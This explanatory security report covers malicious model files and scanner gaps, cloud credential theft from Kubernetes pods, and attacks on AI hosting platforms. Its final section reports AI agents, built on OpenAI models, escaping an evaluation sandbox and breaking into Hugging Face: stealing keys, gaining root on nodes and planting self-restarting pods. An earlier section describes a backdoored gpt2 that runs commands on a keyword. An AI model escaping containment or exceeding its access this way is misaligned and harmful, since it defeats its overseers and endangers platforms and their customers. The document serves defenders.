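In August 2025, Liu and colleagues tested PickleScan, ModelScan and two services that scan models on Hugging Face. They distinguished finding the pickle inside a file from recognising dangerous functions in it. To test the first, they used a function every scanner should recognise, so a miss meant the scanner hadn't read the pickle properly. All four scanners missed the pickle in 19 of the 22 ways libraries load one, because scanners unpack files with their own code, which handles fewer archive and compression formats than the frameworks do.

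Some malformed files crashed a scanner even though the framework could still load them. Liu and colleagues found nine errors that had this effect, seven of which worked against all four scanners. A platform can reduce this risk by rejecting every file that its scanner fails to finish scanning, but this will also reject some good models.

To test whether scanners recognize dangerous functions, researchers searched Python's built-in libraries and three popular packages for functions that could run code, read or write files, or otherwise help an attacker. An automated search, which used a language model to write and test examples, found 104, and manual work brought the total to 133. The best scanner, from Protect AI, missed 89% of them, and the others missed nearly all. These figures apply to attackers who deliberately look for functions the scanners don't list, so they don't measure what share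 of ordinary malicious uploads gets through.

Such gaps can last because developers find them hard to fix or don't consider them flaws. Protect AI updated its scanner after accepting some of the reports. NVIDIA fixed one of two loading routes in its NeMo framework but postponed fixing the other for a year, saying it couldn't do so "without rendering the application unusable." The developers of TorchServe, a program for serving PyTorch models, considered the route in their software an intended feature.

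In a study published in July 2026, Pradhan and colleagues used three methods to put malicious code into each of 1,000 popular models, producing 3,000 malicious files. One method is the replaced component described above. The other two call code from an existing third-party package or from a Python file supplied with the model, and both require the victim to turn off PyTorch's restricted loader. In October, Qin and colleagues published a test on 959 benign and 92 malicious models, including examples from earlier studies. The table compares the two tests and includes PyTorch's loader because Pradhan and colleagues counted its refusals as detections.

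| Tool | Malicious models missed, Pradhan and colleagues | False alarms, Pradhan and colleagues | Malicious models missed, Qin and colleagues | False alarms, Qin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 100% | 0% | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| PickleScan | 100% | 0% | 0% | 28.7% |
| Fickling | 0% | 94.5% | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| ModelTracer | 10.6% | 0% | not tested | not tested |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 32.0% | 1.8% | not tested | not tested |
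| DITTO | not tested | not tested | 0% | 0.7% |

PickleScan missed every malicious model in one test and none in the other. The tests used different models, but the results probably differ mainly because the studies counted warnings about unknown functions differently. When Pradhan and colleagues uploaded sample models to Hugging Face, the site's version of PickleScan marked two of the three methods as suspicious because they used unfamiliar functions. Counting such warnings as detections would raise both PickleScan's detection rate and its number of false alarms, which fits the results of Qin and colleagues. No scanner on Hugging Face flagged the sample with the replaced component.

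Fickling flagged almost every file, whether malicious or benign, so its verdict gives a reviewer very little information. ModelScan's rates in the later test are too favourable because they cover only the files it finished analysing, which were 79.3% of the total. All three established scanners also failed to analyse any of the seven hidden-pickle examples that Qin and colleagues took from the 2025 study.

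DITTO has by far the best balance in the table, but its accuracy depends on the language model that makes the judgement. The main results used DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With the smaller GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious models, mostly simple demonstrations that did no real damage. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, it made no mistakes. An attacker could also write text into a file to mislead the language model. DITTO resisted this in one preliminary test, which is too little evidence to rely on.

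Qin and colleagues also assume that the user's system is clean before the scan, and DITTO treats functions on PyTorch's approved list as routine. They therefore did not test an attack that first replaces one of those functions. DITTO takes about 4.2 seconds per model, compared with roughly 0.2 for the other scanners. The delay is small for a service deploying one model but adds up for a site that scans millions.

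### The case for and against scanning

Some argue that scanning can never be complete, even with better lists, because what a file does depends on the framework that opens it, the packages on the machine and the order of the file's own instructions. Qin and colleagues found, for example, that a file could change one of Python's internal tables so that a later instruction referred to a different function. A scanner has to predict what a file will do before it is loaded, and a change to a library can make that prediction wrong. Attackers can also test their files against open-source scanners in private and upload only the ones that pass.

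Supporters of scanning usually argue that many attackers don't try to evade it. In the PickleBall test, ModelScan caught 75 of the 84 malicious models, most of them real uploads to Hugging Face. Rejecting these files takes a platform little effort and protects people who would otherwise load them. But scanners had originally found those uploads, so the sample excludes any that no scanner noticed. Among the recent popular models that Qin and colleagues studied, Hugging Face had labelled 21 pickle files "unsafe", and manual inspection found all 21 harmless. Popular repositories are unlikely to contain crude malware, so this result doesn't refute the argument for scanning, but it shows that warnings on the most widely used models can be unreliable.

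Scanning seems worth doing for a public repository, where careless and repeated attacks are common and each user loads files on their own machine. It protects a shared inference service much less, because an attacker can try as often as the provider allows and needs only one file to get through. The provider therefore has to plan for a malicious model that passes the scan. Scanning also helps only if the provider acts on the results, and Hugging Face's inference service once ran models that its own scanner had flagged.

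### What a signature proves

Signing a model lets others check where it came from. The publisher computes a short fingerprint of the files and uses a secret key to turn it into a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature against the files, and the check fails if even one byte has changed. A valid signature shows that whoever held the secret key signed these exact files.

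A signature doesn't show that a model's files are harmless, because an attacker can sign a malicious model as easily as anyone else. Signatures therefore give little protection to a service that accepts models from the public. At most, they help the provider link uploads signed with the same key.

Signatures are more useful to a company that deploys its own models. In the Vertex AI flaw that Hadad found, an attacker could replace a company's model between upload and deployment. A server that required the company's signature would have refused the replacement, because the attacker didn't have the company's key. The server would have to check the same copy it loads, since a check at upload would have missed the later change.

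Whoever checks a signature has to know that the public key belongs to the publisher. A thief who steals the publisher's private key can produce valid signatures. A signature covers only the files the publisher included, so if the publisher signs the weights but not the Python code beside them, an attacker can change the code and the signature will still be valid.

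## How code in a container obtains cloud permissions

Once a malicious model has loaded, the code inside it can search for credentials. *Breached in 86 seconds* (Sharma and Sedai, 2026) reconstructs an intrusion on Microsoft's Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) in which a malicious software package reached an inference pod, and identity credentials left the cluster 86 seconds later. The attacker didn't use a catalogued software flaw or escape from the container. Sharma and Sedai work for Microsoft, which sells a product for detecting such intrusions, but the speed is plausible because the code only had to request credentials that the pod could already use.

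### What the code can find

Environment variables are named values that a process receives when it starts. Operators use them for settings, passwords and cloud access keys, and any code in the process can read them. A key stored this way may work for years after an attacker copies it. In Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), about 30% of AWS users with access keys, and a similar share of Google Cloud service accounts, had keys more than three years old. Datadog sells cloud monitoring and security software, and its figures come from its own customers.

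The pod's Kubernetes token is a file that proves to the cluster which service account the pod uses. Operators often give this account more permissions than the minimal default. *JANUS* (2026), which presents an intrusion detection system for Kubernetes, explains that a role lists permitted actions and a binding attaches the role to an account. One type of binding applies to a single namespace, and another applies to the whole cluster. If an operator wants a model server to read its own tenant's secrets but picks the cluster-wide type by mistake, the server can read every tenant's secrets.

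Operators can also mount secrets, making them appear as files inside the container. An inference pod may need a password to download a private model or a container image. Sharma and Sedai found that such pods can hold credentials for image stores, model repositories and build systems, in addition to the Kubernetes token and a cloud identity. If one of these credentials allows writing, an attacker could use it to alter software that other machines later run.

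The metadata service is outside the container, but code in the container can often reach it over the network. It matters most in these attacks because it can supply a cloud credential even when the operator hasn't put one in the pod.

An attacker may not need any of these if the container already has full rights over its node. Sharma and Sedai report that nodes with graphics processors often run containers with these rights because the hardware requires them. Code in such a container can frequently take over the node without an escape technique.

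### What the metadata service is for

Cloud providers create virtual machines from standard images, so a new machine starts without its identifier, location or network settings. It gets them from the metadata service, whose address is the same on every machine and works only from inside the machine. The service also provides temporary credentials for the machine's role, so administrators don't have to store a permanent key in the image.

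A Kubernetes node needs these credentials for its own work. AWS's *Restrict the use of host networking and block access to instance metadata* explains that every node in its Elastic Kubernetes Service (EKS) receives permissions to join the cluster and assign network addresses to pods. According to Datadog's *EKS cluster allows pods to steal worker nodes' AWS credentials*, the default role can also download every container image in the account and list its computing resources.

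When software on the node needs to use the role, the exchange has four steps:

1. The software asks the metadata service which role the machine has.
2. It requests credentials for that role, and the service returns temporary ones.
3. It attaches proof of those credentials to a request to another cloud service, such as the image store.
4. The cloud service checks what the role may do and carries out or refuses the request.

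No step in this process identifies the program requesting credentials. The metadata service treats any request from the machine as the machine's own, and a pod's requests leave through its node. A pod that can reach the service can therefore obtain the node's credentials and use them to make requests that the cloud accepts as the node's. Wiz obtained a node's role at Hugging Face this way.

*Kubernetes Security Best Practices*, from the cluster management software company Rancher, warns that pods can reach the metadata address by default on the hosted Kubernetes services of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and DigitalOcean. Besides cloud credentials, the metadata service may hold the credentials that the node's agent program uses to communicate with the cluster. An attacker who gets both can act as the node in the cloud account and inside Kubernetes.

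### Session tokens on Amazon

The first version of Amazon's metadata service answers any simple request. This made it a common target for server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a web application fetch an address the attacker chose and return the result. An attacker who chooses the metadata address receives the machine's credentials.

Amazon released a second version of its instance metadata service in 2019. According to AWS's *How Instance Metadata Service Version 2 works*, a program must first send a PUT request, a type of web request normally used to store something, and state how long its session should last, up to six hours. The service returns a session token and responds with an error to any later request that doesn't include a valid one. The token works only on the machine where it was created, and the service refuses to create one if the request has a header showing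 that another server forwarded it.

These rules stop most forged requests. Frichette, a security researcher, notes that an attacker who controls only the address a web application fetches is unlikely to get the application to send a PUT request. But a malicious model runs the attacker's own code, which can request a token correctly and use it to get the credentials. Requiring session tokens therefore does little against a malicious model unless something also keeps the token from reaching the pod.

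### The hop limit

Amazon limits how far a session token can travel by using a counter that every internet packet carries. The counter falls by one each time a machine forwards the packet, and when it runs out, the next machine discards the packet. This also stops lost packets from circulating forever. According to AWS's *Configure the Instance Metadata Service options*, an administrator can set the limit from 1 to 64 hops.

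A program running directly on the node is one hop from the service, so it receives the token even when the limit is 1. A pod normally has its own network inside the node, so the node has to forward the reply to it, which takes a second hop. The node discards the reply if the limit is 1, so the pod can get the token and then request the node's credentials only if the limit is at least 2.

The limit applies only to the reply that carries the token. If the machine still accepts version 1 requests, a pod can get credentials without a token, so the limit has no effect. Both settings have to be right:

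| Session tokens | Hop limit | Can an ordinary pod get the node's credentials? |
|---|---|---|
| Optional | 1 | Yes, with a version 1 request |
| Optional | 2 | Yes, with either version |
| Required | 2 | Yes, with a version 2 request |
| Required | 1 | Normally no |

An administrator could easily set the combination in the first row by accident. AWS determines each setting separately, checking the machine's launch settings first, then the account defaults, then the image. AWS's documentation gives an example in which the account sets the hop limit to 1 and the image requires tokens, but a launch setting makes tokens optional. Someone who checked only the hop limit would wrongly think the node's credentials were safe from its pods.

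### Exceptions to the hop limit

A pod on the host network uses its node's network connection directly, so the token reaches it in one hop. Some monitoring and networking programs need this access to see the node's traffic. A model server rarely needs it, and an operator who grants it anyway removes the protection.

Amazon's other container service, the Elastic Container Service (ECS), has a less obvious exception. ECS runs containers in units called tasks. Latacora's *ECS on EC2* (2025) reports tests of three ways to connect tasks to the network, all with tokens required and a hop limit of 1. The limit stopped tasks in "bridge" mode, which share a virtual network inside the machine, from reaching the metadata service. It didn't stop tasks in "host" mode or in "awsvpc" mode, which gives each task its own network interface. AWS recommends awsvpc because it gives operators more control over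 traffic, but the separate interface also puts the task one hop from the metadata service.

Latacora, a security consultancy, says Amazon's usual network filters can't close this gap. Operators of awsvpc tasks can block the service with a setting in the agent program that manages tasks on the machine. In host mode, the equivalent setting also stops the task from using its own role, and Latacora found no good way to block only the service.

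In an attack called ECScape, a malicious container can obtain other tasks' credentials even if the machine's role has few permissions. The container gets the machine's credentials from the metadata service and uses them to impersonate the agent. ECS's control plane then sends it the credentials of every task on that machine, including tasks with far broader roles. After ECScape became public, AWS warned in its documentation that containers on customers' own machines can access one another's credentials. Fargate, a version of ECS in which Amazon manages the machines, doesn't share a kernel or network interface between tasks.

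### Amazon's current defaults

Amazon has both raised and lowered its default hop limit. In August 2020, AWS's *Amazon EKS now supports EC2 Instance Metadata Service v2* (2020) announced a limit of 2 for new and updated managed node groups, because a limit of 1 didn't work for containers with their own networks. Many applications relied on the node's role at that time, and the higher limit let them adopt session tokens without losing access.

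The stricter default came with Amazon Linux 2023, the operating system that new EKS nodes use from Kubernetes version 1.30 onward. AWS's *Upgrade from Amazon Linux 2 to Amazon Linux 2023* gives a limit of 1 for managed node groups if the customer doesn't supply a launch template (a saved set of machine settings). If the customer's template specifies a custom machine image, the default is 2. AWS's *IMDSv2* also gives 2 for machines that customers launch from the Amazon Linux 2023 image, to accommodate containers. All these configurations require session tokens by default.

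EKS Auto Mode, in which Amazon manages the nodes more fully, is stricter. According to AWS's *EKS Auto Mode data plane*, it requires tokens and sets the limit to 1, which blocks every pod that isn't on the host network. AWS says customers can't change this setting.

Two clusters with the same version of Kubernetes can therefore differ in whether a malicious model can get the node's credentials. Large machine learning companies often build their own images to include drivers for graphics processors, so they are more likely than most customers to have a limit of 2. Some software also needs the higher limit. HashiCorp's *Terraform Enterprise FDO fails to start with EKS version 1.30* describes how the stricter default stopped the company's infrastructure management program from getting credentials. Raising the limit fixes this quickly, but the higher limit applies to every ordinary pod on the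 node, including any that load strangers' models.

### Giving each pod its own identity

Programs often have good reason to use cloud services, so blocking access to the node's credentials is easier if pods can get credentials from another source. All three large cloud providers can attach a cloud identity to a pod's Kubernetes service account.

Amazon's newer method is EKS Pod Identity. AWS's *Understand how EKS Pod Identity works* explains that when a pod starts, the cluster gives it a token and environment variables with the address of an agent on the node. The agent obtains temporary credentials for the pod's role and makes them available inside the container. Amazon's software libraries find the agent automatically. In an older method, IAM roles for service accounts, the library exchanges the pod's token for credentials without an agent.

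Amazon's libraries search several places for credentials and use the first valid ones they find. If a container has an old access key in an environment variable, the libraries may keep using that key after the operator has set up Pod Identity. The application works normally, so the operator may not notice that the old key is still there for an attacker to read.

Workload Identity Federation for GKE (Google Kubernetes Engine) gives a pod its own identity instead of the node's when the pod contacts the metadata address. According to Google Cloud's *About Workload Identity Federation for GKE*, a substitute metadata server on each node intercepts the request, requests a token from Kubernetes that identifies the pod's service account, and exchanges it for a cloud access token that normally lasts one hour. The application makes the same request as before. Google has deprecated an older protection,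 metadata concealment, which hid some of the node's data but never restricted access to the node's service account, according to Google Cloud's *Protecting cluster metadata*.

Azure has a similar history, according to *Module 7.3* of KubeDojo's free Kubernetes course. Microsoft's first system also intercepted pods' metadata requests. Its replacement, Microsoft Entra Workload ID, lets Azure accept the cluster's own tokens as proof of a pod's identity, so operators don't have to store a password in the cluster. Microsoft sets this up in advance in AKS Automatic, the more managed version of its Kubernetes service, and leaves it to the operator in AKS Standard.

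Azure's protection for the node's credentials is less mature. Microsoft's *Block pod access to the Azure Instance Metadata Service (IMDS) endpoint (preview)* says every pod in an AKS cluster can reach IMDS by default. Operators can block this access, but the feature is in preview and Microsoft doesn't intend it for production use. It also can't run alongside several add-ons, including those for Azure Machine Learning and deploying AI models. Operators who use these add-ons have to rely on a network policy, which Microsoft's *Best practices for cluster security and upgrades in Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS)* recommends for every namespace that holds users' workloads.

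The providers differ most in whether a pod identity also cuts off the node's credentials:

| | Amazon EKS | Google GKE | Azure AKS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the pod's own identity | Pod Identity, or IAM roles for service accounts | Workload Identity Federation | Entra Workload ID |
| Does turning it on block the node's credentials? | No, the operator also needs a hop limit of 1 or a network policy | Yes, because the substitute server takes over the address | No, the operator also needs the preview restriction or a network policy |
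| Pods that can still get the node's credentials | Pods on the host network | Pods on the host network | Pods on the host network |

Google's arrangement is safer when an operator overlooks a step, but the operator still has to turn it on for clusters that lack it. Trend Micro, a security company, warns that pods on GKE have full access to the node's metadata unless the operator specifies a setting.

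A malicious model can use the permissions of its pod's identity, since the model server has to be able to use them too. A pod identity therefore limits the damage only if the operator keeps those permissions narrow. EKS Pod Identity allows one role per Kubernetes service account, so if a model server and a data-cleaning program share an account, the model server also gets the other program's access. Platforms that run strangers' models should probably give the pods that load them no cloud role and have a separate, trusted program fetch the files.

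### Permissions as a directed graph

Researchers represent an attacker's steps from one credential to the next as a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Each point is something an attacker might hold, such as a pod, a role, a password or a collection of models. An arrow from *u* to *v* means whoever holds *u* can obtain *v*.

The reach of a starting point *s*, written *R*(*s*), is the set of points that someone can get to from *s* by following arrows, including *s* itself. To find it:

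1. Put *s* in the set.
2. Add every point that an arrow leads to from a point already in the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.

A pod that can reach the metadata service can use its node's role. If that role can download the company's container images, and one of them contains a database password, the pod can also access the database, even though no administrator gave it permission to do so.

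It is hard to find the ways permissions can pass from one entity to another. Hu and Khurshid (2023), in *TAC*, reviewed more than 14,000 AWS operations and found 219 patterns by which this can happen. Some are hard to guess from a policy's name. For example, the ready-made policy AWSMarketplaceFullAccess sounds as if it concerns buying software, but it lets its holder start a new machine and assign it a privileged role. Code on that machine can then act as an administrator of the whole account (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025, *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study*).

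This example also shows a limit of the simple graph, because the attacker needs permission both to start a machine and to assign the role. Giving each permission its own arrow to "administrator" would exaggerate the danger, so the graph needs an extra point that represents holding both, with the arrow starting there. Permissions to edit policies are even harder to represent, because an attacker who has one can grant new permissions, which adds arrows to the graph. A cautious analyst draws arrows from such a permission to everything the edited policy could grant.

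### An illustrative example with three clusters

Suppose a company runs three clusters, A, B and C, each serving models for different customers. The example is invented and leaves out most of what a real cluster contains. Each cluster has three points: a pod that loads uploaded models, the node's role, and the customers' stored models. The arrows are:

- from each pod to its node's role, because the metadata service is open
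- from each node's role to an administrator credential, because a deployment program left the credential where nodes can read it
- from an administrator credential to every pod, node role and model store in the clusters it manages

In the first arrangement, all three clusters share one administrator credential, so the graph has ten points. An attacker uploads a malicious model to cluster A. The attacker's reach starts with pod A, then grows to include A's node role and the shared credential. The next step adds A's models and everything in B and C, which brings the reach to all ten points.

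In the second arrangement, each cluster has its own administrator credential, which makes twelve points in total. The attacker again goes from pod A to A's node role and then to A's administrator credential. This credential gives access only to cluster A, so the attacker reaches only four points: the pod, the role, the credential and A's models. Customers in B and C are safe from this attack, even though the attacker used the same malicious model and the same open metadata service as in the first arrangement.

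| Arrangement | Points in the graph | Reach from pod A | Customers' model stores exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared administrator credential | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| One credential per cluster | 12 | 4 | 1 |
| Either, with the metadata service blocked in A | 10 or 12 | 1 | 0 |

Blocking the metadata service in A protects all three model stores from an attacker who starts there. But if the clusters share credentials, an attacker who starts in B can still reach A when B's metadata service is open. The company would have to block the service in every cluster, whereas separate credentials limit the damage if it misses one.

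Separate credentials reduce the number of clusters an intrusion exposes, but they don't make a first intrusion less likely. Suppose each of three clusters has an independent 10% chance of an intrusion in a given year. The chance of at least one intrusion is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%, whether or not the clusters share a credential. With a shared credential, any intrusion exposes all three clusters, so the expected number exposed is 3 × 0.271, or about 0.81. With separate credentials, an intrusion exposes only the cluster where it occurs, so the expected number is 3 × 0.1, or 0.3.

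These gains depend on an attacker having no other way to move between clusters. If A's node role could also change the container images that B and C run, an attacker could put malicious code in an image and enter both clusters when they next started it. The attacker could then collect the other two administrator credentials, which would undo the benefit of separating the clusters.

According to Google Cloud's documentation, clusters in the same project share a pool of identities, and Google identifies a pod by its namespace and service account name. If pods in two clusters have the same namespace and service account name, they have the same cloud identity. Someone who controls one cluster can therefore create a namespace and service account with the names another cluster uses, and obtain that cluster's access. Google advises customers to put clusters in separate projects, or to use different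 names, unless they trust every cluster in the pool.

### How common excessive permissions are

Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) made the most detailed recent measurement in *Permissions on the Loose*. They studied 789 open-source applications that they collected from GitHub in October 2025. The applications were written for AWS Lambda, a service that runs small programs on demand. Their tool identified the cloud operations in each application's source code, determined the permissions those operations required, and compared them with the permissions the developers had requested.

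Of the applications studied, 47.7% had excess permissions. On average, an application had 418.75 permissions and needed 1.55. A few careless policies can raise this average enormously, so it is a poor guide to a typical application. Developers can write a wildcard, a symbol that stands for every action in a service, and one wildcard for Amazon's file store grants 106 actions. Applications with wildcards had an excess ratio 274 times that of applications without them.

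For attack chains, it matters more that 18.8% of the applications had unneeded permissions that could help an attacker gain others. When all of an application's functions shared one policy, they had about 96 times the permissions they needed, compared with 3.6 times when each function had its own.

None of these applications was a hosted machine learning platform, and open-source projects may be less careful than companies with security teams. The tool could also have missed some permissions that an application needed. The results are still relevant to model servers, because these also tend to need only a few operations and their developers choose roles in much the same way.

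Figures from companies' production systems come mainly from vendors. In 2024, using data from thousands of organisations, Datadog found that more than 18% of virtual machines on AWS and 33% of those on Google Cloud had sensitive permissions. In its 2026 study, based mostly on data from September, 14% of organisations ran virtual machines in their AWS management account, up from 9% a year earlier. This account controls all of an organisation's other AWS accounts, so one compromised machine there can expose the whole organisation. On Azure, Sharma and Sedai report that 51% of the software identities they observed were completely inactive, but they don't say how many identities or customers they studied. An unused identity can still give an attacker access, and its owner has less reason to watch it.

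The best available data series on metadata access is the share of Amazon machines that require session tokens. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* for 2023 put that share at 21%, up from 7% in 2022. It was still below half in Datadog's 2024 edition, and Tafani-Dereeper put it at about half in 2025, with older machines lagging. Datadog didn't publish a new figure in 2026.

About half of the machines in the 2025 study therefore still accepted version 1 requests, for which the hop limit offers no protection. The other half includes machines with a hop limit of 2, whose ordinary pods can also get the node's credentials. So the share of machines open to a malicious model could be higher than the share that accept version 1 requests, but many of these machines don't run containers, and some operators block the metadata address with network policies.

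## Attacks on shared hosting services: Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core

In 2024, Wiz used a malicious model to take a node's credentials at Hugging Face, then used them to extend its access. Its researchers also got into Replicate and SAP AI Core that year, but through a container and a training job, respectively. In July 2026, Hugging Face suffered a real intrusion that began with a malicious dataset.

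### From an altered gpt2 to the cluster's secrets

Wiz tested whether Hugging Face's Inference API isolated different users' models from one another. The researchers copied gpt2, which had the configuration files the platform needed, and changed its pickle so that loading it would give them a remote command line. They uploaded the copy as a private model. The platform's pickle scan only produced warnings, so it couldn't have stopped them. When the researchers requested a prediction, the service loaded the file and ran their code.

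They then built a version that was easier to use. Once loaded, its code changed the functions that Hugging Face used to return a model's answers. The model still answered ordinary questions, so a person testing it with normal prompts would have noticed nothing. If a prompt contained a keyword the researchers had chosen, the model ran a command and returned the output as its answer. Blocking the pod's outgoing connections would probably not have stopped the researchers, because their commands and results passed through the service's normal interface.

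The code ran in an EKS pod that could get the node's credentials from the metadata service. EKS accepts cloud credentials as proof of identity inside a cluster, so the researchers could use the node's role to obtain a Kubernetes token that identified them as the node.

To create a valid token, the attackers also needed the cluster's name. They tried to guess it from the name of the role and failed. Then they noticed that the role had the default permission to list the account's virtual machines, and that a label on the machines contained the cluster's name. The name was the last thing they needed, and they got it through a permission that looks harmless in a review.

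Acting as the node, the researchers listed the pods in the cluster, looked up their own pod and read the secrets associated with it. Wiz says these secrets proved that an attacker could move laterally within the cluster.

### How far Wiz got

Wiz's published steps end with the researchers obtaining the secrets. They don't include opening another customer's model, and the article mostly describes what an attacker "could" do next. Wiz's later entry in its incident database states that the researchers did "achieve cross-tenant access to other customers' models, spaces and datasets." Elsewhere, the same entry says only that a malicious model could have gained this access. This weaker claim fits the published steps better. The researchers may have confirmed more and left it out, perhaps to protect Hugging Face, but outsiders can't check this.

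The article also attributes the attack to "container escape techniques", but in the steps it describes, the code stayed inside the container and requested credentials over the network. A stronger barrier between the container and the node's kernel would therefore not have stopped the attack by itself.

### The registry behind Spaces

Wiz's second finding at Hugging Face involved a Dockerfile submitted to Spaces, not a model file. The researchers first put their code in the command that runs when the container starts, but it ran in a restricted, well-isolated environment. They then moved the code to the build instructions, which ran on a different system.

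From there, Wiz's researchers could see a connection to an internal container registry, where the platform stores finished images. The registry also held other customers' images, and any build job could download or overwrite all of them. If an attacker had replaced a customer's image, Hugging Face would have run the attacker's code the next time it started that customer's application. Wiz established that it had this access but inferred the potential harm, since it doesn't report overwriting anyone's image.

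Running customers' build instructions is part of the service, so the only weakness here was the registry's lack of access control. The attack therefore had a single stage, but it extended to every customer with an image in the registry. The researchers didn't need a node's credentials or privilege escalation.

### Hugging Face's response in 2024

Hugging Face announced that it had "resolved all issues related to the exploit" and had separated and strengthened the areas where it runs models. It didn't describe the individual repairs or say which of its clusters they covered. Wiz had recommended requiring session tokens with a low hop limit and requiring authentication for the registry, but Hugging Face didn't say whether it had done either.

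By then Hugging Face was also a Wiz customer and used Wiz's products to find software flaws and cloud configuration errors. The two companies published their accounts together, and neither had much reason to dispute the other's. According to Wiz, Hugging Face was still using its annual penetration test to check whether the repairs were sufficient.

Hugging Face considered banning pickle files but continued to accept them, partly because many people used them for low-risk work and tests. This made containment more important. The company said it might end support for them later.

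### Replicate

Replicate accepts customers' containers, so the Wiz researchers could submit one with their own program inside and didn't need a malicious model file. They had full rights within the container, but those rights didn't extend to the node.

However, their container shared its network with one of Replicate's own containers, which had an open connection to Redis, a database program that held the queue of customers' prediction requests. Because the connection was unencrypted and Replicate's container had already logged in, the researchers were able to insert their own commands without needing the password. They could then change requests in the queue, for example to make the platform send data to a server they controlled.

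An attacker could have used this to read other customers' prompts and change the answers they received. Wiz reported the problem in January 2024, and Replicate fixed it before Wiz published its findings in May.

This attack chain didn't use a cloud credential, so blocking the metadata service or narrowing the node's role would not have stopped it. The shared network gave direct access to other customers' data. Replicate could have stopped the attack by giving the customer's container a separate network or by encrypting the connection to the queue.

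### SAP AI Core

SAP, a German business software company, offers AI Core for training and running models. Wiz's researchers ran their code on it by submitting an ordinary training job, which the service runs in a pod. Like Replicate, AI Core lets customers run their own code by design, so the researchers did not need to exploit a flaw to get started.

SAP restricted the pod's network access by routing its traffic through a proxy program. It also prevented customers from running jobs as root, but they could choose other user identities, including the one the proxy used. The network rules exempted the proxy's own traffic, so a job running under that identity could connect to SAP's internal services.

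Several of these services accepted requests from any program that could reach them. A logging service revealed AWS credentials in its configuration. File shares containing customers' code and training data required no password. The most serious weakness was an old version of the server component of Helm, a program for installing software on Kubernetes. This server also accepted requests without authentication. The researchers used it to obtain credentials that let them read and change SAP's internal container images, and then to create a pod with full administrator rights over the cluster.

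As administrators, they could read secrets that customers had stored in AI Core, including credentials for the customers' accounts at other cloud providers. An attacker could have used these credentials to move from SAP's infrastructure into the customers' own systems. Wiz first reported its findings to SAP in January 2024, and in February it found a way around SAP's initial fix. SAP had fixed all the reported flaws by mid-May, two months before Wiz published its account.

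SAP seems to have relied on the network restriction to protect services that had few defenses of their own. Once the researchers got past it, they found several routes to customers' data, and closing one would have left the others open.

### The July 2026 intrusion: entry through a dataset

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an intruder had moved through several of its internal clusters over a weekend. The intruder was a group of AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and runs commands. The agents used OpenAI models that had escaped a test environment during an evaluation of the models' hacking ability. Hugging Face published a reconstruction of the intrusion, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27, and OpenAI later released a technical report based on its own investigation.

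Hugging Face recovered records of 17,613 of the intruder's actions between July 9 and July 13. This number overstates the activity on Hugging Face's own systems, because 4,914 of the actions took place on other organisations' machines during the first two days, according to the security company Anzenna. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 17,613 actions also failed. The intruder spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face, according to trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026).

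The agents began with 14 Hugging Face user credentials that someone had left in a public dataset. OpenAI reports that on July 11, one agent published a dataset designed to exploit the platform's preview feature. A Hugging Face worker running in a pod has to open a dataset's files to show visitors the first rows.

The dataset used HDF5, a format for scientific data that can keep its numbers in a separate file and record that file's location. This dataset pointed to a file on the worker's own disk. The worker read the file and returned its contents as though they were rows of data. The agents obtained the worker's source code and its environment variables, which held passwords and tokens, before they had run any code on the platform.

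The agents had first tried to make the worker fetch the metadata service's address, but this failed because Hugging Face's software rejected every web address outside its own platform. Elastic, which makes security software, notes that the agents then switched to local files, which the check on web addresses didn't cover.

The agents used a second weakness to run commands inside a production pod. A dataset's configuration could tell the loader where to find parts of the data, and the loader treated some of the configuration text as a template with access to Python's functions.

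Hugging Face's first disclosure described both weaknesses as ways to run code and called one of them a "remote-code dataset loader". The later reconstruction corrected the description of the first weakness, which only exposed files. This matters to other platforms because turning off dataset scripts would not have protected the worker's passwords.

Once they could run commands, the agents installed a script on the workers. The script checked a public Hugging Face dataset for new instructions every five seconds and uploaded its results to the same dataset. The traffic went to Hugging Face's own site, which the workers presumably needed access to. OpenAI found that the agents eventually ran code on 41 workers.

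### From one worker to cluster administration

The most important steps took place within a few hours on July 11. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) gives these times, in UTC:

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 17:33 | Used temporary cloud credentials from outside the company to list its networks, clusters and image registries |
| 19:53 | Gained root access to nodes |
| 19:59 | Opened an internal database with a password from the worker's environment |
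| 20:23 | Read one secret object containing 136 production keys |
| 21:23 | Used a stolen key to join a compromised node to the company's private network |
| 22:43 | Used a shared credential to gain administrator access to other clusters |

The cloud credentials came from the metadata service, which the worker's pod could reach. As in 2024, the node's role also worked as an identity inside Kubernetes, but this identity alone gave the intruder fairly little access. OpenAI describes an agent that took the node credentials from a different worker and could read only that node and its pod. The cluster refused the agent's requests for secrets and for wider lists of resources.

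The main intruder gained more access because a node can request service account tokens for the pods it runs. Acting as the node, the agents requested tokens for the program that attaches storage to pods. According to trackr.live, Kubernetes issued tokens valid for 24 hours, and the storage program had permission to create pods anywhere in the cluster.

The agents created a pod with full rights and access to the node's entire disk, which gave them root on the node. Hugging Face had no admission policy (a rule that inspects new pods before the cluster accepts them) that would have blocked this pod. The agents repeated this on eleven nodes with copies that restarted themselves, so deleting the pods would not have removed the agents. The storage program's excessive permission mattered as much as the metadata service, because without that permission the node's credentials would probably not have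 given the agents further access.

The 136 keys included one for Tailscale, the product Hugging Face used for its private network. According to the product's maker (Tailscale, 2026), the key was reusable and gave any machine enrolled with it the same access as Hugging Face's automated testing machines. The agents copied the key to computers outside the company and enrolled 181 machines over several days. They didn't exploit a flaw in Tailscale's software. A key that worked only once, or only from the testing system, would have prevented most of this.

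The keys also included the credential for an internal connector, a service that gave other software access to Hugging Face's clusters. The company had used the same credential for several clusters and had placed it in a Kubernetes group with unlimited rights. This let the agents extend their reach from one cluster to others, and they gained administrator access to two clusters within one second, according to Hugging Face.

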